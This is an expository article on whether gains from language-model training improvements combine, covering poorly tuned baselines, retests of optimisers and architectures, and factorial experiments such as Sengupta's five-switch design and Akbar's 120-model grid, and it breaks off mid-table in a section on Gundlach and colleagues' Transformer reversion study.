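Using the same recipe for every variant does not ensure that the recipe suits the baseline. A badly chosen setting can make a new method look useful when the method only compensates for that setting.

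Suppose the baseline's learning rate is four times too low, which raises the loss by 0.08 nats. Optimiser change A only makes every update four times as large. Its inventors keep the old learning rate and correctly measure a 0.08-nat reduction in loss. Another group publishes change B, which enlarges the updates by the same factor in a different way and gets the same reduction. A developer who combines A and B gets updates 16 times as large as the baseline's, which is four times too large. If updates that are four times too large raise the loss as much as updates that are four times too small, the combination performs no better than the baseline.

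| | Gain at the old learning rate (nats) | Gain over a tuned baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.08 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.08 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0 | 0 |

Raising the baseline's learning rate would also have gained 0.08 nats. After that, neither change can add anything, because each one helped only by correcting a learning rate that was too low. By contrast, if two good changes each shift the best learning rate, retuning recovers their full gains.

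In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used baseline was poorly tuned. Several papers on new optimisers had compared their methods with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, using settings from OpenAI's GPT-3. Tuning only the learning rate in those settings made training up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters. Of the ten published optimisers they list, eight were reported to give a 2× speed-up, about as much as this one adjustment gives. Selecting lucky results may explain part of the difference between claims and retests, but repeating the experiments with new random seeds would not correct the baseline's learning rate.

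The paper that introduced the optimiser Sophia tuned the learning rate of its baseline, AdamW, but its data loader did not fully shuffle the training text. Poor shuffling made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with proper shuffling, so the baseline was tuned to a faulty setup. Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia for models under half a billion parameters.

Larger models can also have weak baselines. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* describes training every architecture at its two or three best learning rates. The plain 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's baseline Transformer, which was trained on the same data with the same budget. A model with an architectural change could therefore beat Nvidia's baseline by two points and still score lower than a well-tuned model without the change.

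The learning-rate schedule can cause a similar error. Suppose a baseline and a new method each run for 100,000 steps and finish with the same loss, but the baseline takes eight hours and the new method takes six. A plot of loss against time shows the new method ahead at six hours, and its inventors report a 1.33× speed-up. By then the baseline has completed only 75,000 steps, and its learning rate is still fairly high, so its parameters keep bouncing around a good solution instead of settling into it. A baseline scheduled to finish in 75,000 steps might match the new method at six hours.

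### What remained after fair tuning

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this scheduling error in several of the papers whose methods they retested. They examined six methods:

- layer stacking, which trains a shallow network and then doubles its depth by copying the layers
- layer dropping, a version of stochastic depth that skips more layers as training goes on
- selective backprop, which trains mostly on the examples with the highest loss
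- RHO loss, which prefers examples that the model finds much harder than a small reference model does
- the optimisers Lion and Sophia

Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours and lowered the learning rate to its final value by the end of that budget. To make times comparable between computers, they calculated training time by multiplying the number of steps by the time one step takes on a reference machine. They also tuned each method's hyperparameters. The table gives scores on an instruction-following test for T5-Base, a Transformer that reads one text and writes another.

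| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking gained 4.7 points in six hours but was behind the baseline at 24 hours. It saves time early in training, while the network is shallow, so it helps more in shorter runs. Adding it to a recipe for a long run will probably bring little or no benefit.

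Kaddour and colleagues tested the two methods that choose training examples on BERT, a Transformer that fills in missing words. After 24 hours, the baseline's loss was 2.10, compared with 2.16 for RHO loss and 2.18 for selective backprop. Choosing examples takes time, so these methods complete fewer training steps in the same time. In a 12-hour test that did not count selection time, RHO loss reached 2.19, against 2.21 for the baseline, but scored lower than the baseline on a set of language tasks. Selective backprop did not beat the baseline's loss in that test either.

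Wen and colleagues tuned the optimisers more thoroughly. They compared AdamW with ten others on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter. The tuning had three stages:

1. On six small settings, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. They repeated this until nothing improved.
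2. On six larger settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

To check the third stage, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The best loss from that search was within 0.003 nats of the loss with the predicted settings. They then measured each optimiser's speed-up over AdamW in the same way as a compute-equivalent gain, but counted training tokens instead of compute.

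| Optimiser | 130 to 520 million parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon and Soap | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| Kron and Scion | About 1.3× | Not tested |
| NAdamW | Under 1.2× on average | About 1.1× |
| Mars and Cautious | Under 1.2× on average | Not tested |
| Lion and Adam-mini | At most 5% slower, sometimes faster | Not tested |

The first four optimisers treat the network's weights as matrices, while AdamW and the others in the table adjust each parameter separately. No speed-up exceeded 1.4×. The gains of Muon, Soap and Kron grew with the number of tokens per parameter but shrank as the models got larger. At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster optimisers no longer improved accuracy. With 193 billion training tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten language tests, Muon 66.98% and NAdamW 66.70%.

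The results for the largest models also suggest that most of Muon's remaining gain comes from Nesterov momentum, a way of looking ahead when averaging recent gradients. Muon combines this momentum with matrix updates. NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov momentum, was about as fast as Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. If Nesterov momentum helps both optimisers equally, the matrix updates added little at that size.

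### A competition that counts tuning

Another way to compare methods fairly is to make tuning part of the method. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses AlgoPerf, a competition that drew 18 entries from ten teams. Entrants could change the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, regularisation settings, batch size and order of the data, but not the network or the computer. Entries had to train networks to a fixed target on each of eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation. The organisers also tested entries on modified versions of six tasks that used, for example, a different activation function or normalisation layer. An entry that failed on a modified version lost its score on the original task.

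In one division, each entry supplied one range of hyperparameters for all tasks, and the organisers sampled five configurations from it. They recorded the time of the fastest successful configuration, repeated this five times, and took the median. The other division allowed no outside tuning, and any time spent searching for settings counted as training time.

The winner of the first division used Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser, and trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline. Kasimbeg and colleagues report that its overall score was 0.78 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.57 for the baseline. In the second division, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%. It used Schedule Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule.

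The winner, Shampoo, had a much larger advantage on some tasks than on others. According to the published times, it was 2.3× as fast as the baseline on a molecular-property task but only 1.05× as fast on one of the speech tasks. It was the fastest entry on just two of the eight tasks and took more than twice as long as the fastest on translation, but it won because it was reliable. Leaving out each task in turn changed the winner in only one of the eight cases.

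The modified tasks provide some evidence about stacking, since they show whether an optimiser's gain survives a small change to the network. Shampoo was between 1.01× and 3.6× as fast as the baseline on all six modified tasks. On translation, its speedup carried over to the modified network and grew from 1.08× to 1.4×.

### Whether the retests are too strict

Inventors can object that a retest used the wrong settings for their method. Narang and colleagues checked this with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the standard settings, its loss early in training was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, and the best reached 2.265, closing about three fifths of the gap. Only two of the 25 did better than the standard settings. They argue that a truly useful change should work without special tuning, and that if tuning were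 the main problem, more of the 51 variants would have happened to work well with the shared settings.

Retesting optimisers with the baseline's hyperparameters can mislead, because different optimisers need different settings. Wen and colleagues found that Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, whereas AdamW needed about 0.1. Kron beat AdamW only with a weight decay near 0.5, so it would have failed a retest that used AdamW's setting. Lion's poor results in Kaddour and colleagues' tests may have a similar cause, since Wen and colleagues later found it at most 5% slower than AdamW. Lion and Sophia caused numerical failures when Kaddour and colleagues first added them to their BERT code.

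A common baseline can also favour one method through a setting that seems unrelated to it. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports extensive tuning, but in its tests Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with their own benchmark to batch size. Their runs used at least 400,000 tokens per step, while the other benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used 20,000 to 100,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Mars is designed to reduce that noise. The gain from Muon or Mars therefore depends on the batch size.

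Another objection is that the retests use models that are too small. Zhao and colleagues' version of HyperConnections, which adds several parallel paths between layers, scored 2 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and became unstable at 3 billion. The inventors of HyperConnections reported favourable results from a model of 671 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues left out part of the original design. *Physics of Language Models* also warns that differences between carefully tuned architectures can almost disappear when models of 1.3 billion parameters are trained on 100 billion tokens, and most of the retests are smaller than that.

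The evidence on whether optimiser gains hold at scale is mixed. Wen and colleagues predicted from their smaller runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several large models trained with Muon, including GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. These models show that Muon works at scale, but not how much it gains over a tuned AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. MuonH, a variant that holds the size of the weight matrices fixed instead of using weight decay, kept a gain of 20 to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 nats below AdamW's, but the researchers chose both optimisers' settings by hand, so the AdamW baseline may have been weak.

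The measure of success can affect the result as much as the model's size. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, on two small language models and two image models. When the comparison was by training time, Muon still won on images but lost on language, because its optimiser step took more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues compare by tokens because, they argue, a good implementation can cut this overhead to under 10%.

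Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that Muon's advantage can also disappear after fine-tuning. AdamW did better once models had been pretrained on enough data, and larger models reached that point at fewer tokens per parameter.

### What single tests leave open

These studies mostly test one change at a time, so they measure how many changes help and by how much, but not how much of each gain remains when the changes are combined. Smaller individual gains can still severely limit the combined gain, even if the changes stack perfectly. If three changes to different parts of a recipe are each reported to give a 2× speed-up, perfect stacking would give 8×, but only 1.33× if each really gives 1.1×.

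A change that fails a retest may still help in a different recipe. A larger replay memory did almost nothing for DQN alone but helped agents that used multi-step targets, and a language model change could similarly depend on another component.

A few of the retests include pairs of changes. Zhao and colleagues tested QK-Norm, which rescales two of the inputs to attention, and Selective Attention, which learns to ignore distracting tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, the changes added 0.53 and 0.45 points separately but only 0.23 together. At 3 billion, they added 1.40 and 1.08 separately and 1.19 together. The pair scored below QK-Norm alone at both sizes, which suggests that the two changes overlap. However, the shortfall at 1.2 billion is only about twice the noise, and the one at 3 billion depends on a single baseline run, which may have scored low by chance.

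In Narang and colleagues' data, relative attention and SwiGLU stacked much better. They reran their tests on a baseline that used an older method of encoding each token's position. Replacing that method with relative attention lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.838, and adding SwiGLU to the older baseline lowered it to 1.806. If the two gains had added up fully, the loss with both changes would have been 1.779. The measured loss was 1.789, so the pair kept about 88% of the combined gain, and the shortfall of 0.01 nats is no larger than the likely noise.

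## Testing combinations systematically with factorial experiments

The retests described so far included only a few pairs of changes. Factorial experiments test many combinations of the same changes. They are uncommon in language modelling, partly because they need so many runs, but several groups ran them in 2026.

### Five changes in a small language model

Sengupta started from an eight-layer Transformer with 51 million parameters and created versions of it by turning each of five changes on or off. Sengupta trained every version on 300 million tokens of web text.

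| Switch | Change |
|---|---|
| G, attention gate | Each attention layer learns how much of its output to let through |
| M, Muon | Muon updates the hidden weight matrices in place of AdamW |
| S, extra normalisation | The network rescales the output of each sub-layer as well as its input |
| E, mixture of experts | In seven of the eight layers, a router sends each token to 3 of 32 small sub-networks, and one shared sub-network is always active |
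| H, Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Six attention layers become recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token |

Some switches change more than one thing. To offset the gate's extra parameters, Sengupta made the feed-forward layers narrower, so G tests whether a gate is a better use of those parameters than width. M also raises the learning rate from AdamW's 0.002 to 0.016. H also removes position information from the two attention layers that remain. E keeps the number of parameters that process each token at about 52 million but raises the total to 161 million.

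Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two seeds. For a given seed, every combination received the same batches of text in the same order.

### Contrasts and aliasing

Sengupta summarises the 16 results with contrasts. The contrast for a switch is the average loss of the eight combinations with the switch on, minus the average of the eight with it off:

contrast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + s₁₆y₁₆) / 8

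Here y is the loss of a combination, and s is +1 if the switch is on and −1 if it is off. A negative contrast means the switch lowers the loss. For a pair of switches, s is the product of their two signs, so the contrast compares combinations where both switches are on or both are off with combinations where only one is on. Adding the pair's contrast to the contrast of one switch gives that switch's effect when the other is on, and subtracting it gives the effect when the other is off.

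This design is efficient because every run contributes to every contrast. If one run has noise σ, a contrast from 16 runs has noise of σ/2, compared with about 1.4σ for the difference between two runs. Testing each of five changes alone against a baseline with the same precision would take eight seeds for each of six configurations, or 48 runs, and would give no information about interactions.

Running only half the combinations causes aliasing, which means that some effects cannot be separated from each other. Sengupta's 16 combinations are those with an odd number of switches on, so the gate is on exactly when an even number of the other four is on. Any joint effect of the other four that depends on whether an even number of them is on would be counted as part of the gate's effect. Similarly, the contrast for M and H also includes any three-way interaction between G, S and E. More seeds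 do not help, because they repeat the same 16 combinations. To separate the effects, Sengupta would have to run some of the missing combinations.

### The gains and their interactions

Experts gave the largest average gain, followed by Muon, the hybrid and the extra normalisation. The gate gave no average gain. The contrasts below are in nats.

| Switch | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
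| E | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.098 |
| M | −0.049 | −0.053 | −0.051 |
| H | −0.037 | −0.036 | −0.037 |
| S | −0.019 | −0.020 | −0.019 |
| G | +0.002 | +0.002 | +0.002 |

The results from the two seeds agree closely. From the repeated runs, Sengupta estimates that a mean contrast must be larger than about 0.0043 nats to be distinguishable from noise. Four of the five switches and six of the ten pairs exceed that threshold. In the next table, each gain is the drop in loss from the first change, so a negative gain means that the change raised the loss.

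| First change and its partner | Contrast for the pair | Gain without the partner | Gain with the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, with the hybrid | +0.0122 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Muon, with the gate | +0.0116 | 0.062 | 0.039 |
| Normalisation, with experts | −0.0111 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Muon, with experts | −0.0092 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| Gate, with experts | −0.0068 | −0.009 | 0.005 |
| Gate, with normalisation | −0.0052 | −0.007 | 0.003 |

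Muon, for example, lowers the loss by 0.0506 nats on average. Its contrast with the hybrid is +0.0122, so its gain is 0.0506 + 0.0122 = 0.063 nats without the hybrid and 0.0506 − 0.0122 = 0.038 with it. The two changes overlap, and because an interaction is symmetric, the hybrid's gain also falls, from 0.049 nats with AdamW to 0.024 with Muon. The 0.024-nat reduction is two fifths of Muon's gain and half of the hybrid's.

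The extra normalisation helps more in a model with experts. It lowers the loss by 0.0194 nats on average, and its contrast with experts is −0.0111, so the gain is about 0.008 nats without experts and 0.031 with them. A developer who tested it on an ordinary Transformer might reject it as too small to matter, though the gain is nearly four times as large with experts.

### How much of the separate gains survived

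Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine. The ten pair contrasts appear to support this, since the overlaps and dependences nearly cancel, summing to only −0.004. However, the contrasts average over combinations that already contain other changes, whereas a paper that introduces a change usually adds it to a plain baseline.

The 16 combinations include all five single additions but not the plain baseline. The 15 contrasts and the final loss of the model with all five changes (3.679 nats) determine the loss of every combination, including 3.879 nats for the gate-only model. Sengupta also trained the baseline and reports that adding the gate alone lowered its loss by 0.019 nats in seed 0, so the baseline's loss must have been about 3.898 nats. Subtracting each single-addition model's loss from the baseline's gives the gain from each change by itself.

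| Change | Average gain across combinations, seed 0 | Gain when added alone, seed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.096 | 0.088 |
| Muon | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Hybrid | 0.037 | 0.075 |
| Normalisation | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Gate | −0.002 | 0.019 |
| Sum | 0.199 | 0.288 |

All five changes together lowered the loss by about 0.22 nats, roughly three quarters of the 0.288 expected from adding up the gains of each change made alone. The shortfall of 0.07 nats is about four times the noise in this calculation, though it rests on one baseline run. On the loss curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their own Transformer, the measured gain would be equivalent to about 3.5× the compute, while multiplying the individual gains would give about 4.9×. These figures are rough because the curve comes from a different model and dataset.

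The same figures suggest that some interactions involve three or more changes. If changes interacted only in pairs, the gate would have had almost no effect on the plain baseline, but it gained 0.019 nats. Sengupta's design mixes interactions among three or more changes with the pairwise ones, so the figures in the table of pairs are less certain than the close agreement between the seeds suggests.

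The gate is the clearest example of a gain that doesn't stack. It helps alone but has no effect on average when combined with other changes. According to the pair contrasts, it lowers the loss by 0.010 nats with AdamW and raises it by 0.013 with Muon. But Sengupta did not train a model with the other four changes and no gate, so a developer can't conclude that the gate should be removed from the full recipe. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 in both seeds.

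### What the small model leaves uncertain

Sengupta tuned one learning rate for each optimiser but did not retune it for each architecture, which could have created some of the interactions. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) compares ordinary Transformers with versions that have no feed-forward layers, and reports that Muon's best learning rate differed by a factor of two between them. If the hybrid also has a different best rate, part of its overlap with Muon would disappear after retuning.

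The amount of training also matters. In the same comparison, each architecture did best with a different optimiser after 5 billion tokens, but this difference disappeared by 30 billion. Sengupta's models were trained on only 0.3 billion tokens. For normalisation, scaling up may change the ranking. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) extrapolates from small runs to compare two placements of a Transformer's normalisation layers. One placement performs better at large scale if both designs share a loss floor, but the other eventually performs better if each has its own.

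The gain from experts is hard to compare with the others because the expert model has three times as many parameters in total. Sengupta did not match training time or running speed between combinations. Sengupta also used the same validation text for the early tuning and the final comparison, which could slightly favour the chosen settings.

A bug can also look like an improvement. During development, a normalisation routine leaked part of the next token to the model, but only at one layer width. The loss was very low until Sengupta found and fixed the leak, which tests at smaller widths had missed. A bug like this, which appears only in some configurations, would show up in a factorial analysis as a strong interaction.

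### How noisy a training run is

With one seed, Sengupta's design has 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate, which leaves no data for measuring noise. The usual solution is Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and estimates noise from the spread of the small ones. It gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats per run, almost six times the 0.0036 measured from repeated runs. Under Lenth's estimate, only experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out, while the extra normalisation and all the interactions looked like noise. The assumption that most effects are zero fails here because the five changes came from papers in which they had worked, so most of their effects were real.

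Other small models have given similar or larger estimates. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. It was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters changed and 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed. Fixing either source of randomness therefore removes little of the noise, so a comparison is still inexact when every configuration gets the same batches. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures the average gap between the training-loss curves of two repeated runs, and the reported ratios imply a gap of about 0.011 to 0.016 nats for a 124-million-parameter model. Noise also depends on the recipe. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs of a 111-million-parameter model agreed closely except when the learning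 rate was both very high and constant. In that case the loss sometimes spiked, and some models never recovered.

At 0.0082 nats, Sengupta's margin would have been about 0.010 instead of 0.0043, and only three of the six interactions would have passed. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) shows the effect on a single small gain more clearly. It compares a new looped architecture with a standard Transformer of 191 million parameters. The looped architecture's loss was 0.0047 nats lower with the first seed, 0.0011 higher with the second and 0.0064 lower with the third.

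*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that researchers seldom repeat runs in comparisons between 1 and 8 billion parameters. This is because runs at that scale take so much compute. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the pre-pretraining experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so the researchers repeated only the configuration that mattered most.

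Two architectures initialized with the same seed can still start with different parameter values. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether removing a component from a model altered the benefit of a change in the data. The smaller model drew its random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 parameter groups that the two models shared began with different values. The estimated interaction was −0.69. After the researchers copied the shared parameters from one model to the other, it was +0.07, which was within the margin of error of zero.

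### One memory, three kinds of attention

In *ATMA*, Akbar (2026) ran every combination in a larger design, so no effects are aliased. The design crosses three kinds of attention, five regularisation settings and three on/off switches, giving 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120 models. Each has about 370 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. One switch adds a recurrent memory, a running summary of the text similar to the one in Sengupta's hybrid. Another limits attention to the last 1,024 tokens during training, and the third adds a penalty for attending to irrelevant text.

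The kinds of attention differ mainly in how they handle position. RoPE, the usual choice, encodes the distance between tokens. NoPE has no position encoding. Polar, Akbar's own design, keeps the information retrieved from earlier text separate from how much of that text matched.

Akbar tested the models on text like their training data and on finding a number hidden in a text of 64,000 tokens, about 31 times as long as the training sequences. The following table shows averages of Akbar's published results over the 20 models in each group.

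| Attention | Loss without memory | Loss with memory | Gain in loss | Gain in finding the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar | 3.343 | 3.180 | 0.163 | 47.8 points |
| NoPE | 3.216 | 3.146 | 0.070 | 4.6 points |
| RoPE | 3.162 | 3.154 | 0.008 | 0 points |

The improvements in loss from memory and RoPE overlap. RoPE beats Polar by 0.18 nats without memory but by only 0.03 with it, likely in part because a recurrent memory reads the text in order and so supplies some of the position information that attention without RoPE lacks. On the long texts, memory and Polar depend on each other. Polar with memory found 50% of the digits, while Polar without memory found only 2.5% on average and RoPE with memory found none. A ladder that kept changes according to their loss would have led to NoPE or RoPE and missed the combination of Polar and memory.

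Akbar trained each of the 120 models only once, but the averages are still informative because models that differ only in regularisation or the two other switches act as rough repeats. Adding memory improved Polar's search score in all 20 matched comparisons, by 7.5 to 92.5 points, a range too wide for any one comparison to be reliable. It improved NoPE's score in 11 of 20. The recipe Akbar chose for longer training had the highest search score of all 120, at 92.5%. Luck may have contributed to that score, which was nearly twice the average for Polar with memory. After about 9.8 billion tokens of training, the recipe scored 92% on artificial filler text and 16% on text from real documents.

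Models with nearly the same loss at the training length may perform very differently on longer texts. In a later check on the NoPE models, three training runs finished within 0.004 nats of one another on texts of the training length, but their losses on texts of 256,000 tokens were 4.07, 9.90 and 10.77 nats. The runs differed in seed and hardware, and Akbar could not determine which caused the gap.

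### Small costs that add up

The changes in these experiments are meant to improve the model. Developers also make choices that speed up training or make it more stable at a small cost in quality, and these costs can compound too. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models with about 7 billion parameters each, using the same data and learning-rate schedule. They varied four choices that the Olmo, Llama and Qwen model families make differently:

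- normalisation, mainly whether to rescale attention inputs with QK-norm
- grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some attention parameters
- a sliding window, which limits three of every four layers to the last 4,096 tokens
- the length of the training sequences, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens

Each model trained on 140 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion in long sequences. Bertsch and colleagues tested the models on HELMET, a set of tasks with long texts. The scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

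A sliding window lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by 9 points on average in models with it. Most of the other choices also did little harm alone. The worst model combined grouped-query attention, a sliding window and a version of QK-norm, and its score fell by far more than the sum of the separate losses. Counting how many of the four choices a model includes accounts for 67% of the variation in scores, and predicts them better than a statistical model that gives each choice its own separate effect. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the choices all restrict attention in some way, and that a model can perform well with one restriction but not several. Some of the restrictions may overlap, since models with all four did not necessarily do worse than models with three.

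The loss at the end of ordinary training explained only 29% of the variation in HELMET scores. QK-norm stabilises training and gave the larger of the two single gains in the pair that Zhao and colleagues tested, but it was among the most harmful of the four choices for long texts. Adding it to a Llama-style model and moving the normalisation layers together lowered the HELMET score by 3.8 points. Whether changes stack therefore depends on which ability a developer measures. Developers find out late whether they stack for long texts, because they usually extend a model's context length near the end of training.

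The experiment took about 170,000 GPU hours. It covered only some of the possible combinations, and the models could not all start from the same values because their designs have different parameters. But the ranking of three representative designs stayed the same after five times as much long-text training, and the gap between two designs persisted when Bertsch and colleagues trained them on 2 trillion tokens.

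### Cheaper designs that test fewer combinations

Some researchers test each change alone and then all of them together. Grigorev (2026) did this in *IMU-1* with four architectural changes to a 70-million-parameter model. QK-norm lowered the training loss by 0.020 nats, an attention gate by 0.002, a shortcut that passes information from the first layer to later ones by 0.013, and a depth-dependent rescaling by 0.012. These reductions add up to 0.047 nats, while the four changes together lowered the loss by 0.053. Grigorev takes the difference as a sign of synergy.

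The difference of 0.006 nats is too small to show that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. It is calculated from six runs, with the baseline counted three times, so its noise is about 3.7 times that of a single run. Even at Sengupta's low estimate of 0.0036 nats per run, that is 0.013 nats. In Grigorev's next comparison, the baseline scored 3.297 and the model with all four changes scored 3.250, a gain of 0.047. The same two configurations had earlier scored 3.247 and 3.194, a gain of 0.053. All the losses in the later comparison are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the program rounded them to 16-bit precision, so the 0.047 gain is uncertain by up to 0.016. The gains probably do add up, but the data can't show whether combining the changes gives slightly more than that.

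Another compromise is to add changes one at a time and then remove them in reverse order, so that each change is tested in two different settings. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (2026) tests five on/off options this way in a model that generates crystal structures. Several components that had helped in earlier prototypes no longer did, and one consistently made training worse. Some effects depended on which other components were present, but they were too small to confirm without more random seeds.

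Some combinations of changes cannot be trained. *Cramming* (2022) trains a version of BERT on one graphics processor in a day, using an aggressive learning-rate schedule that works only if the network normalises the input of each layer. Restoring only the original architecture or only the original training settings therefore broke the comparison, and the ablation had to keep a minimal set of changes to each. A factorial experiment on these two groups of changes would have no results for the combinations that fail to train, and those failures would be the strongest evidence that the groups depend on each other.

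### Seven years of recipes and data

Testing whole recipes instead of single changes makes it feasible to study a longer span of progress. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that tested seven model recipes with each of seven text collections, one recipe and one collection for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the architecture, optimiser and schedule. The collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web crawl. The researchers trained one model for each of the 49 combinations, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations per model, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

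They then fitted an additive model to the scores:

score = overall mean + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

It explained 88% of the variation. The researchers conclude that gains from recipes and data are mostly independent, so improving either one helps without the other.

Their compute figures fit this conclusion less well. At 10¹⁹ operations, seven years of recipes gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7×, and the data gave 12.0×. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44×. But the researchers estimate the joint gain, from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025, at 1.57× a year. That compounds to about 15× over six years (a figure they do not report), which is only a third of 44×. The error ranges do not close the gap. The range for the joint rate, 1.49× to 1.65× a year, gives 11× to 20× over six years, while the low ends of the recipe and data ranges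 multiply to 26×.

If each separate gain was measured with the 2019 version of the other ingredient, the gap means the two gains overlap. The newest recipe would then give a 3.7× gain on old data but only about 1.25× (15/12) on the newest data. The newest data would give a 12× gain with the old recipe and about 4× with the newest.

An additive model can explain most of the variation in scores even when two improvements overlap heavily. In an invented, noise-free grid of seven recipes and seven datasets, each newer recipe adds 1.2 points on the oldest dataset, and each newer dataset adds 1.5 points with the oldest recipe. The gain from each newer recipe shrinks by 0.2 points with each newer dataset, reaching zero on the newest.

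| | Oldest data | Newest data |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest recipe | 0 | 9.0 |
| Newest recipe | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The newest recipe alone gains 7.2 points and the newest data alone gains 9.0, which would total 16.2 if the gains added. Together they gain only 9.0, so the recipe adds nothing to the newest data. The additive model still explains 88% of the variation across the 49 cells, because recipes and data both matter in most of the grid. Their gains overlap most when the newest recipe is combined with the newest data, which is the combination a developer would use.

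Overlap is not the only possible explanation for the gap. If every combination gained the same number of points from each doubling of compute, additive scores would imply gains that multiply. Several things could break that link, though the grid can't show which of them did:

- The newest recipe may help less in very small runs. To show a 44× gain, the newest combination would have to match the oldest with 44 times less compute, at about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The researchers name some parts of OLMo-2, such as its normalisation layers, that may pay off only in larger models.
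- Scores on multiple-choice tests flatten out near the level of guessing. A tiny model may fail to reach the target score however good its recipe and data are.
- The additive model describes scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, whereas the 3.7× and 12.0× gains apply at 10¹⁹. The amount of interaction may differ between the two.

Each cell of the grid has a single seed, although the scaling curves behind the compute figures have at least three per point. So the 12% of variation that the additive model leaves unexplained includes both interactions and noise from the choice of seed. That noise may be considerable, given how much benchmark accuracy varied between seeds in *Physics of Language Models*.

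The four most important combinations are the oldest and newest recipes, each trained on both the oldest and newest data. Running each combination with several seeds at a range of compute budgets would show directly whether the newest recipe still gains 3.7× on the newest data. Larger budgets would also help, because the researchers expect careful data filtering to matter less for big models, and their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations.

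## Reverting many improvements at once in the Transformer

The grid of seven recipes and seven text collections changes a whole recipe at a time, so it can't show whether the gains from a recipe's parts predict its total gain. Gundlach and colleagues made that comparison for the Transformer in a paper first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer with older ones, first one at a time and then four together. They also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded Transformers, to see how the gap between the two designs changes with the size of the training run.

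### One part at a time, then four together

The starting point is an ordinary modern Transformer shrunk to 3.6 million parameters. It reads web text in stretches of 128 tokens and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 72 million in all. For each test, the researchers replaced one component and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. They replaced five kinds of component:

- the activation function, where the modern choice is SwiGLU and the older one GeLU
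- the position encoding, where the older sinusoidal method adds a fixed pattern of waves to each token, and the rotary method turns the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position
- the normalisation, which modern Transformers apply before each attention or feed-forward layer (pre-normalisation) and the original Transformer applied after it (post-normalisation), and which also comes in two versions, LayerNorm and the simpler RMSNorm
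- the learning-rate schedule
- the optimiser

The table sets the compute of the modern recipe to 100.

| Recipe | Compute to reach 5.3 nats |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 100 |
| With a different learning-rate schedule | Under 105 |
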